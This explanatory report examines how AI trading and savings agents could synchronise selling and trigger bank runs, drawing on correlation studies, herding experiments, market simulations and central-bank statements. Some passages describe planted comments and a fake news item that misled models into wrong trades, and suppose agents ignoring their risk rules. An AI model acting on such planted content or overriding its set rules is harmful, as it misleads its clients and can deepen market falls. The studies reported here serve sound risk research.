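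The formula comes from the average correlation between the views of two randomly chosen agents. They have nothing in common in the part *h*. In the remaining part, 1 − *h*, they always have *r* in common, and they share the rest only if they use the same provider, which happens with probability *H*. The average correlation is therefore (1 − *h*)*C*. The average view of *N* agents with an average correlation of *ρ* varies as much as that of *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] independent agents. As *N* grows, this number approaches 1/*ρ*, which is the formula above.

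With *H* = 0.66, *r* = 0.48 and *h* = 0.4, *C* is about 0.82 and the average correlation is about 0.49. Ten agents then count as 1.8 independent ones, while a hundred or a million count as 2.0. At *H* = 0.28, a large population counts as 2.7 independent agents. If every agent had a different provider, *H* would be practically zero and a large population would still count as only 3.5.

The inputs differ greatly in quality. Kohli takes *H* = 0.66 from StatCounter's figures on worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. The value of 0.28 comes from Menlo Ventures' estimate of what companies spent on access to models in 2025, when three providers had 88%. Both describe the general AI market rather than the money that agents manage. Kohli suspects that true concentration among consumers is higher than 0.66, since several consumer products run on the same underlying models.

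The value of *r* comes from an experiment by Ross and colleagues. Kohli also tries 0.78, the correlation between two leading models' measurements of sentiment in an earlier study. The value of *h* has no measured source at all. Kohli assumes 0.4 and tests values from 0.2 to 0.9. Putting these alternatives into the formula gives very different answers:

| Assumptions | *H* = 0.66 | *H* = 0.28 | *H* near 0 |
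|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's baseline (*r* = 0.48, *h* = 0.4) | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| More agreement between providers (*r* = 0.78, *h* = 0.4) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Little personal context (*r* = 0.48, *h* = 0.2) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Mostly personal context (*r* = 0.48, *h* = 0.9) | 12 | 16 | 21 |

The result depends most on *h*, the input with the least evidence behind it. A million agents are equivalent to a dozen independent investors if they mostly respond to their own clients' circumstances, but to only one or two if they mostly repeat the model's opinion. Platforms could measure *h* by giving the same agent different clients' files on the same day and recording how much its advice changes.

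Even a correct effective number covers only views about what to buy or sell. In Kohli's simulation, a low number led to crowding in individual shares, but automatic risk controls contributed more to selling across the whole market.

### Trades that the price does not explain

If a share trades at $100 and is worth $120, every competent trader should buy it. Because this kind of agreement is useful, Ross and colleagues looked only for agreement that the gap between price and fair value didn't explain. They gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied that gap, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part of its trades that the price gap explained, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models.

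The number of models is seven in the paper's text but eight in its list, which has two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They range from the tiny Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

The remainder for a single model had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over many models should shrink this towards zero if their remainders are unrelated. With a variance of σ² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average over *N* models is

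(1 − *ρ*)σ²/*N* + *ρ*σ²

and the second term doesn't shrink, however many models are added. Ross and colleagues call it the risk floor and put it at 0.010, nearly half the variance of one model. With eight unrelated models, the variance would fall to about 0.003, but with this floor it falls only to about 0.011. Dividing 0.010 by 0.021 gives Kohli's *r* of 0.48.

The floor may overstate the danger, because the remainder isn't all error. In each scenario, all the models saw the same trend and analysts' opinions, and they may have had good reasons to respond similarly.

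Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests had more similar remainders, while sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlation. The evidence for this is weak. If the seven models were among the eight on the list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, too few to rule out an effect.

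The title's claim that better models can create riskier systems also needs more than a rise in correlation. A weak model makes more random mistakes, which reduce its correlation with other models. A better model could therefore have a higher correlation but a smaller remainder, so the floor, which is the product of the two, could stay the same or fall. Ross and colleagues accept that the floor rises only if correlation grows faster than the remainder shrinks. They report a single floor for the whole set of models, so their experiment doesn't show whether better models have a higher floor.

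Models agree even more closely in live calls. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were to buy 97% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.03 independent ones (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96)). Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while the majority of three independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

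Part of that 0.96 follows from the optimism alone. Three advisers who always recommend buying will be right and wrong on the same days, even if they reason in different ways. Zhang also doesn't count "hold" as a call. Sell calls made up 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls, but they hardly ever came when the other two had also made a call on the stock, so the figure leaves out much of its disagreement with them. The record comes from one person's system over nine months in one market.

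The number of model families that traders have installed can also overstate the diversity of those that actually trade on the day of an important announcement. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents from each of three families of open-weight models. When they added one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to an announcement without changing its facts, every family traded less on average, and the mix of families among the active traders changed. The families' responses mostly pushed in the same direction, though in one case they offset each other and net orders barely moved.

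### When the shared view is false

Agreement makes prices more accurate when the shared view is right. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, the true value of a share jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, and most closely when all the traders were AI agents.

*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds a similar benefit in real markets, where prices took longer to absorb information during ChatGPT outages. In its theoretical model, the benefit grows with adoption up to a point and then shrinks as traders' errors become more correlated.

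Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI agents, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always traded in the right direction when the comments were ordinary, but did so only 42% of the time in this test. The test was severe because the comments also told agents to trade on the lower figure, and the market had no informed investors to bet against them.

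Kohli tested how much the damage from a false report depends on who receives it. A simulated shock made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days, and Kohli compared the result with the same market without the shock.

| Where the shock enters | Share of agents affected | Peak fall in the market, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| The dominant consumer provider | 80% | 105 |
| The largest provider to companies | 40% | 67 |
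| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 19 |
| All providers at once | 100% | 122 to 128 |

Reducing the affected provider's share from 80% to 10% cuts the peak fall by more than four-fifths, from 105 basis points to 19. This is the best argument for using a variety of models, but ten providers also give an attacker ten targets. If each is as likely to be compromised as the dominant one was, falls happen ten times as often, and ten falls of 19 basis points add up to 190. Variety is then worth having only if one large fall does more harm than ten small ones. It probably does when large falls force investors with borrowed money to sell, because damage then grows faster than the number of failures, as explained earlier.

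Variety doesn't help if the same false report affects every model. When Kohli applied the shock to all providers, the fall was 122 basis points with one dominant provider and 128 with ten equal ones. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) suggests that such a report is possible, since a single planted item changed the trading decisions of four models from three companies.

### Agreeing without copying

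Agents can reach the same view separately, or one can copy another. Economists say traders are herding when they ignore their own information and copy the crowd, but discussions of AI often use the word for both cases. If agents couldn't see one another's trades, copying would stop, but agents with similar models and the same news would still agree.

The strongest evidence that AI agents could make markets calmer comes from an experiment on whether traders copy each other. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) reran an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had carried out with 32 finance professionals in London. Traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each has a private signal about its value that is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and all earlier trades. Before each trade, they must say what they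 would do after a good signal and after a bad one. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

In the first version of the experiment, traders always do best by following their own signal. The AI agents did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, the price reacts slowly to trades, so copying other traders is sometimes profitable. The AI agents followed their own signal in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The AI agents never herded in either version, but in about 9% of decisions in the first version, they ignored their signal and traded against the crowd.

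These results matter because copying can inflate bubbles and turn a few nervous sales into a widespread sell-off. A later draft, Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), uses the results to simulate longer periods of trading. Prices reached the true value faster with AI traders than with people, and in the first version this held even when half the traders were human.

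The agents' explanations show why they didn't copy earlier traders. In one case from the second version, the price was 62 and most earlier traders had bought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy after the first and sell after the second. But the earlier purchases were also evidence of a high value, and including them raises the valuations to 96 and 83, so the agent should have bought either way. Hansen and Lee found that agents often ignored the trading history. When they told the agents when copying would be profitable, the agents copied in 47% of decisions, and their average profit in the experiment's currency rose from 3.8 to 15. A firm that tunes its agents for profit might therefore reintroduce some herding, though outside a laboratory nobody can tell an agent exactly when copying is profitable.

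Models that don't copy each other could still make many of the same trades. In the second version of the experiment, three of the four models followed their own signal in every decision, so their trades differed only because the experiment gave them different signals. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a discussion of the paper, Liu points out that almost all the information available to AI is public, and asks what would count as private information for an agent in a real market. Hansen and Lee write in the later draft that if traders use AI to decide whether news is good or bad, their signals may become more alike and markets more correlated.

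One of their variations, which made red the good signal and green the bad one, against convention, shows how a shared fault could work. In the second version, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 98.5% with the usual colours to 51%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as before. In a market where everyone used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all the traders would have made the same mistake without seeing one another's decisions.

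No one appears to have directly rerun the Federal Reserve experiment with newer models, and the closest tests had conflicting results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) uses a different market, in which a stock is always worth 14. Its AI agents tended to keep the price near that value. But Hansen and Lee cite work by Muntoni (2025) in which AI traders' steadier prices depended on the models' settings and instructions.

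*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), by Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, found much more copying among AI agents than a well-known experiment had found among people. Agents based on 13 models took turns recommending songs from a list of 48. Some could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and others couldn't. Seeing the counts shifted the agents' choices about nine times as much as in the experiment with people, or four times as much when the list also put popular songs first. People's choices drifted back towards the better songs in 15 of 16 trials, but the agents' choices generally didn't. The comparison is loose because the people listened to music and the agents read lyrics.

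The difference in tasks may explain much of the conflict. The song agents had no private signal of known accuracy and no reward for being right, so they had little to weigh against the number of recommendations. How agents learn each other's opinions also matters. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) redesigned an earlier herding test so that agents had to infer these opinions from a discussion instead of reading a tally, and herding shrank or disappeared.

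Models with higher scores on general tests copied less in the song experiment but agreed more in the trading scenarios of Ross and colleagues. Both findings rest on a small number of models. If both hold, better models will copy less but still make more similar decisions.

Similar models may keep making the same choices even when competition penalizes them for it, as it does traders who pay too much because they buy what everyone else is buying. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this with a game in which 11 agents repeatedly choose one of two sides and the smaller side wins. A single agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than ten using the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though the result was noisy. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and with six, the Pro agents did worse than the weaker ones. Chong and colleagues then gave each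 agent a private random number that it could use to choose differently from the others. In the logs, few choices followed the number, and the advantage did not return.

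## Synchronised selling in financial markets

Two AI agents that disagree about every company on the stock market can still sell on the same afternoon if both follow a rule that cuts their owners' holdings when prices swing more than usual. Many investment funds have followed such rules for decades. Sales made under these rules can trigger more sales, because they push prices down and make the swings larger.

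### How a fall in prices leads to more selling

Suppose an investor has £100,000 and an agent keeps 60% of it in shares. The agent follows a volatility target, a rule under which it holds fewer shares when volatility (the typical size of price swings) rises. Until now, share prices have moved by about 1% a day.

1. Prices fall 3% in a day, and the shares are now worth £58,200.
2. The agent updates its measure of volatility. A common method gives the latest day 6% of the weight and the past 94%, so the measure rises from 1% to √(0.94 × 1² + 0.06 × 3²), or about 1.22%.
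3. To bring risk back to its old level, the agent cuts the proportion in shares from 60% to about 49%, which means selling nearly £10,000 of shares.
4. If many agents do the same, their sales push prices down again, and the measure of volatility rises further.

No one in this sequence has changed their mind about any company. The rule would also trigger selling after a 3% rise, because squaring the move removes its direction. The selling therefore counteracts sharp rises but adds to sharp falls.

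The loop gain, *k*, is the size of the further price move that agents cause in reaction to a price move, as a fraction of that move. If *k* is 0.5, a 3% fall leads to sales that cause another 1.5%, which lead to another 0.75%, and so on. An initial move *p* becomes

*p* + *kp* + *k*²*p* + … = *p* / (1 − *k*)

A 3% fall therefore becomes 6% at *k* = 0.5, 15% at *k* = 0.8 and 30% at *k* = 0.9. When *k* is high, a small error in estimating it changes the result a lot. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and prices keep falling until the agents have nothing left to sell or something else stops the fall.

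Kohli expresses the loop gain, slightly simplified here, as the product of four factors: the agentic share (the fraction of the market's value that agents manage), the fraction of that money under a selling rule, the amount each such portfolio sells per unit of price fall, and the effect of those sales on the price.

The third part depends on the rule. Suppose the investor never wants to have less than £80,000 and tells the agent to hold shares worth three times the cushion, which is the portfolio's value above that floor. With a £100,000 portfolio, the cushion is £20,000, so the agent holds £60,000 in shares. If share prices fall 10%, the portfolio is worth £94,000, the cushion shrinks to £14,000 and the agent may hold only £42,000 in shares. Its shares are still worth £54,000, so it sells £12,000 of them, which works out at 1.2% of the original portfolio for each 1% fall in prices.

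If agents manage 5% of the market, half of that money follows this rule, and selling 1% of the market's value lowers prices by 5%, then *k* is 0.05 × 0.5 × 1.2 × 5 = 0.15. A 3% fall becomes about 3.5%. With the other numbers unchanged, *k* would reach 1 if agents managed 33% of the market.

This calculation assumes that selling twice as much moves the price twice as far. Measurements of large orders suggest that the effect grows roughly with the square root of the amount, so selling four times as much only doubles the fall. Each further sale then lowers the price by less than the one before, so a cascade tends to limit itself. Buyers also take up some of the shares over the following days.

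The effect on the price also grows with volatility. In Kohli's version of the square-root law, sales equal to a full day's trading lower the price by 1% when daily volatility is 1%, and by 3% when it is 3%. A loop that is harmless in a calm month can therefore be much stronger in a turbulent one. The law describes markets with willing buyers, so it may fail in the worst hours of a crash, when buyers withdraw.

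### The crashes of 1987, 2007 and 2010

Portfolio insurance, which many large investors used in the 1980s, worked much like the floor rule above. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by 22.6%. Kohli cites estimates that portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of shares at the time. That was only 2–3% of the US stock market, which had been worth roughly $3 trillion.

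According to the presidential task force that investigated the crash, a typical formula called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. The market fell about 10% in the three trading days before the crash, so the formulas required sales of at least $12 billion. The insurers had sold less than $4 billion by Friday evening and had the rest to sell on Monday. Other traders could guess this and sold ahead of them.

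Gennotte and Leland (1990), whom Kohli cites, offered an explanation of how such a small part of the market could do so much damage. They argued that other investors didn't know how much of the selling came from formulas. These investors took the falling price as a sign that somebody had bad news, so they didn't buy. On this account, the same sales would have done far less harm if everyone had known the reason for them.

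The 1987 crash is good evidence that a rule that makes sense for each investor can be dangerous when many use it, even if they don't account for a large share of the market. It is weaker evidence of how much of the fall portfolio insurance caused, because share prices fell that month in many countries, including some where it was little used. Also, a few large institutions ran portfolio insurance using similar formulas, whereas AI agents could serve millions of small investors with different rules.

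In August 2007, funds that used computer models to pick shares lost heavily within a few days, while the market as a whole moved much less. The funds held similar positions and cut them at the same time, so the shares they owned fell and the shares they had bet against rose. This suggests that agents with similar models may lose money for their users without causing a general crash. But the funds were forced to sell because they had borrowed heavily, and most people who use an investment agent won't have borrowed heavily.

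In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a large investor's algorithm was selling futures contracts on the US stock market. It was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders began passing the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. Share indexes dropped by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The crash shows that a badly chosen trigger can turn other machines' activity into more selling, too fast for people to intervene. Because the market recovered so quickly, the episode provides little evidence about selling that lasts for days.

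### A simulated market with investment agents

None of those crashes involved AI agents, so Kohli built a simulated market of 20 large US companies' shares to estimate what agents might add. The simulation draws the shares' underlying returns from 8,312 real trading days between 1990 and 2022, in blocks averaging 20 days so that turbulent days stay together. The agents' trades then move prices away from the path set by these returns.

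Each day, an agent works through four steps:

- It forms a view of each share, partly from its model provider and partly from its client's circumstances.
- If the client starts a conversation, it adjusts the portfolio to fit that view. The chance of a conversation is 10% on a quiet day and 40% after a market move of twice the usual size.
- It checks the portfolio's risk, whether or not the client has been in touch. Half the agents use a volatility target. Three in ten have a rule that halves the client's exposure to shares after a loss of more than 15% from the portfolio's peak.
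- It makes any trades immediately.

Kohli measures the part of each price change that comes from the agents' trades, adds it up over every five-day period, and reports the fall that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. At an agentic share of 5%, this fall is 141 basis points. This means that on two or three days a year, a five-day period begins in which agents push the market down by more than 1.4%, in addition to any movement from other causes.

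The fall is 62 basis points at an agentic share of 1% and 216 basis points at 15%, so agents with fifteen times as much money cause a fall only three and a half times as large. This pattern comes mostly from the square-root law that Kohli built into the simulation, so it isn't separate evidence for the law.

Agents' holdings matter even when they are a small share of the market, because investors trade only a small part of the market on any day. In the simulation, a normal day's volume is about 0.4% of the market's value. Agents that hold 5% of the market would need to sell only about 8% of their shares to match that volume.

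Kohli compared the agents with a traditional robo-adviser that had identical views, to separate the effect of constant automation from the effect of the advice. The robo-adviser reviewed each client and checked their risk only once every 21 trading days, with reviews for different clients falling on different days. The agents' worst-case selling was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the robo-adviser's. The ratio at a 5% share was 1.82 ± 0.79, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The comparison also doesn't show that agents are worse than people, who can sell in a panic even without software.

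Kohli then replayed seven periods of real market stress and added agents with 10% of the market.

| Period | Fall without agents | Extra fall at the lowest point, in basis points | Largest fall caused by agents along the way, in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 253 | 561 |
| 2000–01, end of the dot-com boom | 26.3% | 109 | 351 |
| 2008, global financial crisis | 67.8% | −148 | 604 |
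| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 178 | 343 |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | 88 | 312 |
| 2020, start of the pandemic | 39.7% | 858 | 939 |
| 2022, slow decline | 17.8% | −15 | 213 |

In 2020 the agents would have deepened the market's fall from about 40% to about 48%. In 2008 and 2022 they would also have sold heavily, but early. They would then have bought shares back as volatility eased, before the market reached its lowest point, so that low would have been no deeper. The danger is therefore greatest in a fast crash, when there is no time to buy back before the bottom.

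The replays may overstate the effect because real prices in 2020 already reflected sales by funds with volatility targets. If agents managed money moved from those funds, rather than additional money, they would add less to the fall.

Ordinary statistics show hardly any of this. Over ten years, the market's annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% with an agentic share of 15%. A supervisor who watched only volatility could reasonably conclude that agents made no difference.

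The loop was also weak. Kohli ran a harsher version with proportional price effects and risk rules for every agent. At an agentic share of 20%, worst-case selling reached 1,052 basis points, but the estimated loop gain was only 0.06, enough to turn a 3% fall into a 3.2% fall. This suggests that agents caused most of the damage by reacting to the same outside shock rather than to one another's sales. However, the estimate could understate the loop's strength during a crash, because it averages over all days and counts only agents' response to the previous day's price.

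### Why provider concentration made no difference

In Kohli's simulation, worst-case market-wide selling was about the same whether agents had independent views or all got their views from a single provider's model. When agents acted more boldly on their views, selling was lower with one provider, at 144 basis points compared with 205 when views were independent.

The main reason is that an agent acting on an opinion about one company usually moves money from one share to another. An agent that favours an airline may sell shares in a supermarket to buy shares in the airline. If a million agents do this together, the airline's share price jumps and the supermarket's drops, but the market as a whole barely moves. The whole market falls only if agents sell shares for cash, and in the simulation they do this mainly because of their risk rules. Those rules use the same measure of volatility whichever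 provider an agent has.

Kohli checked this by making agents act more strongly on their views. The agents' effect on individual shares, excluding market-wide movements, rose from 327 to 445 basis points. Their effect on the whole market stayed about the same, going from 195 to 186 basis points. This fits what happened to the computer-driven funds in 2007.

The square-root law explains why one provider could even reduce the fall. Suppose agents have already bought four units of the airline and sold four of the supermarket. The effects on the two prices are +2 and −2, which average zero. The risk rules then trigger the sale of one unit of each. The effect on the airline's price drops to √3, about +1.7, and the effect on the supermarket's to −√5, about −2.2, so the average falls by only 0.25. Without the earlier trades, it would have fallen by 1. When Kohli replaced the square-root law with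 proportional price effects, the apparent benefit of a single provider largely disappeared, so it would be unwise to rely on that benefit in a real market.

Kohli also simulated 240 economies with random settings and tried to forecast the selling in the second half of each from the first half. Provider concentration had no predictive value. The agentic share explained 23% of the variation. An index that combined the size of agents' net orders, market volatility and the effect of orders on prices explained 56%, and adding the loop gain didn't improve the forecast.

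Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, reach a different conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, using a mathematical argument with illustrative numbers. They treat a fault in a shared model as a shock that hits every agent built on it. Adding more agents doesn't dilute the shock, and they argue that monitoring can't remove the risk either, so firms should limit their dependence on any one model in advance.

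The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Nagaraj and Lee start from a model that has gone wrong, while the agents in Kohli's main runs work as intended. When Kohli corrupted one provider's views, the fall was much larger if that provider had most of the customers, as the previous section described.

Kohli's result also depends on keeping the risk rules separate from the models. A real agent might ask its foundation model how much to hold in cash, or let the model write the risk rule. Agents with the same provider could then end up with the same rule, and concentration would lead to market-wide selling after all.

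### Limits of the simulation

Kohli is an independent researcher working alone, and the paper dates only from 30 October 2026. Many of the results average three or four runs. Worst-case selling is 141 basis points in one part of the paper and 195 in another, for what appears to be the same baseline. The exact figures therefore deserve less weight than the comparisons.

The agents follow equations rather than running on language models. Kohli set the equations to match measurements of how closely real models agree. Real agents may misread an instruction, invent a reason to sell, or ignore the rule because they decide that this crash is different. Kohli's agents cannot make these errors, which could either spread real agents' sales out or bring them closer together.

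The model also has no strategic traders. It represents other investors only as an equation that turns orders into price changes. In a real market, some investors would notice that the agents sell after every sharp fall. They might hold cash ready to buy from the agents, which would soften the fall. Or they might sell before the agents do and buy back at a lower price, as some traders did in 1987.

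Human traders may not steady the market when agents sell. Brunnermeier (2026), an economist at Princeton, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that agents can learn how people think and react, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents, which could make prices harder to interpret. A trader who can't tell whether agents are selling because of a rule or because of bad news has good reason not to buy. Gennotte and Leland saw the same problem in portfolio insurance, though AI agents are harder to understand than portfolio insurers.

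Some assumptions make the simulated market safer than a real one might be. The 20 companies are large, and their shares are easy to sell. The simulation leaves out corporate bonds and smaller companies, where the same sales would move prices further. It also stops agents from selling more than a share's normal daily volume in one day, which limits how far prices can fall.

Nobody has data on what agents buy and sell across a whole market, which is the most basic gap in the evidence. Every result above assumes an agentic share, so a supervisor can't use Kohli's figures to determine how much risk there is today.

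### Selling before others do

Agents could also sell together without any fixed rule. Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Uthemann of the Bank of Canada describe this possibility in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024, revised May 2025). In their theoretical model, a crisis is a choice between running and staying.

In a hypothetical example, a fund can sell its shares today for £97 or wait for them to recover to £100. If other funds sell too, the fund gets £85 on average by selling, but only £70 by waiting, because its lenders force it to sell when the price is lowest. If *q* is the probability that the others sell, the expected value in pounds is 100 − 30*q* for waiting and 97 − 12*q* for selling, so waiting is better only if *q* is below one in six.

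The more funds sell, the more each gains by selling too, which economists call strategic complementarity. The same market can therefore settle into calm or panic, depending on what each fund expects the others to do. Human managers form these expectations slowly and differently, so their sales are spread over several days. AI agents with the same data could all work out within minutes that the chance had passed one in six.

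Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI would make crises faster and more severe by worsening the financial system's existing weaknesses, such as reliance on borrowed money and a shortage of ready buyers. But if agents can see after a small shock that nobody needs to sell, they stay in the market and may even buy, which makes ordinary days calmer. This suggests that calm markets are poor evidence of safety. Kohli's simulation suggests the same, although there the reason is a risk rule that rarely matters on ordinary days.

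The paper supports a conclusion about the direction of the effect but not its size. It uses no data on real agents, and the AI traders in the Federal Reserve experiment didn't copy one another until they were told when doing so would be profitable. But a fund that expects a crisis has a strong incentive to tell its agents to sell before others do.

This kind of selling would also be harder to prevent than the kind in Kohli's simulation, because a platform can change a risk rule more easily than it can remove a client's wish to sell before everybody else. Danielsson and Uthemann find that the likelihood of a crisis depends directly on how effectively the authorities respond to AI.

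### Agents that buy when others sell

Many ordinary investment rules steady the market. Suppose the investor with £60,000 in shares and £40,000 in cash instead wants to keep 60% of the portfolio in shares. After a 10% fall in share prices, the portfolio is worth £94,000, of which 60% is £56,400. The shares are worth £54,000, so the agent buys £2,400 more. Under the floor rule, the agent would have sold £12,000 of shares after the same fall, so five investors with the 60% rule could buy all the shares that one investor with the floor rule sells.

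These purchases reduce the loop gain. If selling rules alone would make *k* 0.5, a 3% fall would become 6%. If other agents buy enough to offset 0.3 of each price fall, *k* drops to 0.2 and the 3% fall becomes 3.75%. If the buyers outweigh the sellers, *k* is negative and the market falls by less than the initial shock. At *k* = −0.5, a 3% fall shrinks to 2%.

Agents may be good at correcting mispriced shares. They can watch thousands of shares at once, they don't get frightened, and a platform can run them at night. In the simulated markets described in the previous section, AI traders often pulled prices towards the true value faster than other traders did. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* noted that greater use of AI in trading and investment could make markets more efficient, but could also lead firms to take similar positions and amplify shocks.

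Buyers can steady a falling market only if they keep buying on the worst day. An agent that keeps 60% of a portfolio in shares can buy more only while it has cash, and its owner may switch it off after a large loss. Professional traders who normally stand ready to buy have risk limits that tighten when volatility rises. An agent might therefore buy after a hundred small falls but sell during a large one. A long record of steadying the market would be weak evidence of what the agent will do in a crash.

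Which effect is stronger depends on how much money follows each kind of rule. Risk rules that trigger selling after losses are easy to market because they offer protection clients want. A client who asks an agent to "limit my losses" is asking for such a rule, probably without realising that many others have too.

### What the Bank of England has concluded

The Bank of England's public warnings have become stronger. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The two statements are compatible, since the first was about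 the present and the second about what agents could do.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) notes that AI agents are becoming more sophisticated. Its summary cites recent incidents as further evidence that agents are hard to control, individually and in groups. It links these developments mainly to cyber and operational risks and to finance's growing reliance on common technologies and providers, rather than to selling in markets.

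According to Business Quarter, the committee also thought that widespread use of agents in markets could speed up movements of investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. But it judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited. The warning is about future use and includes no estimate of the likely damage.

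The same report describes synchronised selling that already happens without agents. Many hedge funds use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. The Bank of England's market intelligence suggested that some of them had contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs by cutting their positions. The effects on other markets, including British government bonds, were limited. If agents come to run strategies like these, they will enter a market where funds already use borrowed money and hold similar positions.

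The Bank of England is trying to get better evidence. In April 2026, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denied.

In June the Bank joined Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, in a project that has language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. According to the BIS launch notice, *Project Logos* (2026), the project aims to let central banks observe how such agents behave, and will also compare them with agents that follow fixed rules and look for the causes of correlated behaviour. The comparison could test one of Kohli's main assumptions,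 that equations can adequately stand in for language models when prices are falling.

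## Bank runs when agents manage deposits

A bank is more exposed when agents withdraw deposits than a company is when agents sell its shares. The company can usually carry on after its share price falls, but the bank has lent out the deposits and can't call the loans back at short notice.

### Why a sound bank can fail

Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million. It has £15 million in cash and £90 million in loans that borrowers will repay over many years, so it owns £5 million more than it owes. If it has to sell loans in a hurry, it gets only 80% of their value.

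On an ordinary day, the bank's cash easily covers withdrawals. If depositors take out £30 million, the bank has to sell £18.75 million of loans to raise the £15 million that its cash doesn't cover, and the loans it has left just cover the remaining deposits. Once withdrawals pass £35 million, the remaining loans no longer cover the remaining deposits. If everyone asks for their money, the bank can raise only £87 million, and the last people in the queue get nothing.

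In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled how a depositor who doesn't need the money immediately decides whether to withdraw it. As with the funds in the previous section, the best choice depends on what the others do. The depositor does better by waiting and earning interest if withdrawals stay below £35 million, and by withdrawing before the others if they don't. Whichever outcome depositors expect will happen, even though the bank's loans are the same in both cases.

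Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, point out that the model doesn't predict which outcome will occur. Any event that everybody sees could start a run, even one unrelated to the bank's loans, if each depositor expects the others to react.

### What agents change

Most people rarely check whether their bank is safe, and moving money takes effort. Suppose it takes an hour of filling in forms, which a saver with £10,000 would pay £50 to avoid. That saver won't move for an extra £25 a year in interest, or because of a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of £10. An agent can watch the news all day and move the money with almost no effort, so either reason is enough. Banks would lose the stability they now get from customers who don't bother to move. But an agent can bring the money back the same evening if the news turns out to be false,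 while a person who has opened an account elsewhere may never return.

Agents may also react to the same trigger, which could be a false story, as in the earlier savings-agent example, or true news. In 2025, the newsletter Fintech Takes described how a bank's own press release could start a run if many uninsured depositors had told their agents to minimise the risk of loss. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* suggests that fraud or a payments outage could also prompt agents to act before anyone has established the facts.

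A shared trigger can also affect depositors who don't use agents. If they learn that many agents withdraw money whenever a bank's share price drops 20%, such a drop gives them a reason to withdraw too, even if the bank's loans are sound.

### The everyday search for interest

Agents would make deposits less stable even if nobody doubted their bank's safety. Curinos' *How AI Agents Could Reshape Competition for Bank Deposits* describes an automatic "sweep" that keeps a set amount in one account, finds the best rate for the rest, opens a new account to hold it, and moves the money back when the owner needs it.

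Savers have already moved large sums this way without agents. According to McKinsey's *The end of inertia*, users had shifted $268 billion of idle cash into the Chinese money-market fund Yu'e Bao by 2017. Raisin, a mainly European marketplace for savings accounts, has attracted more than $80 billion.

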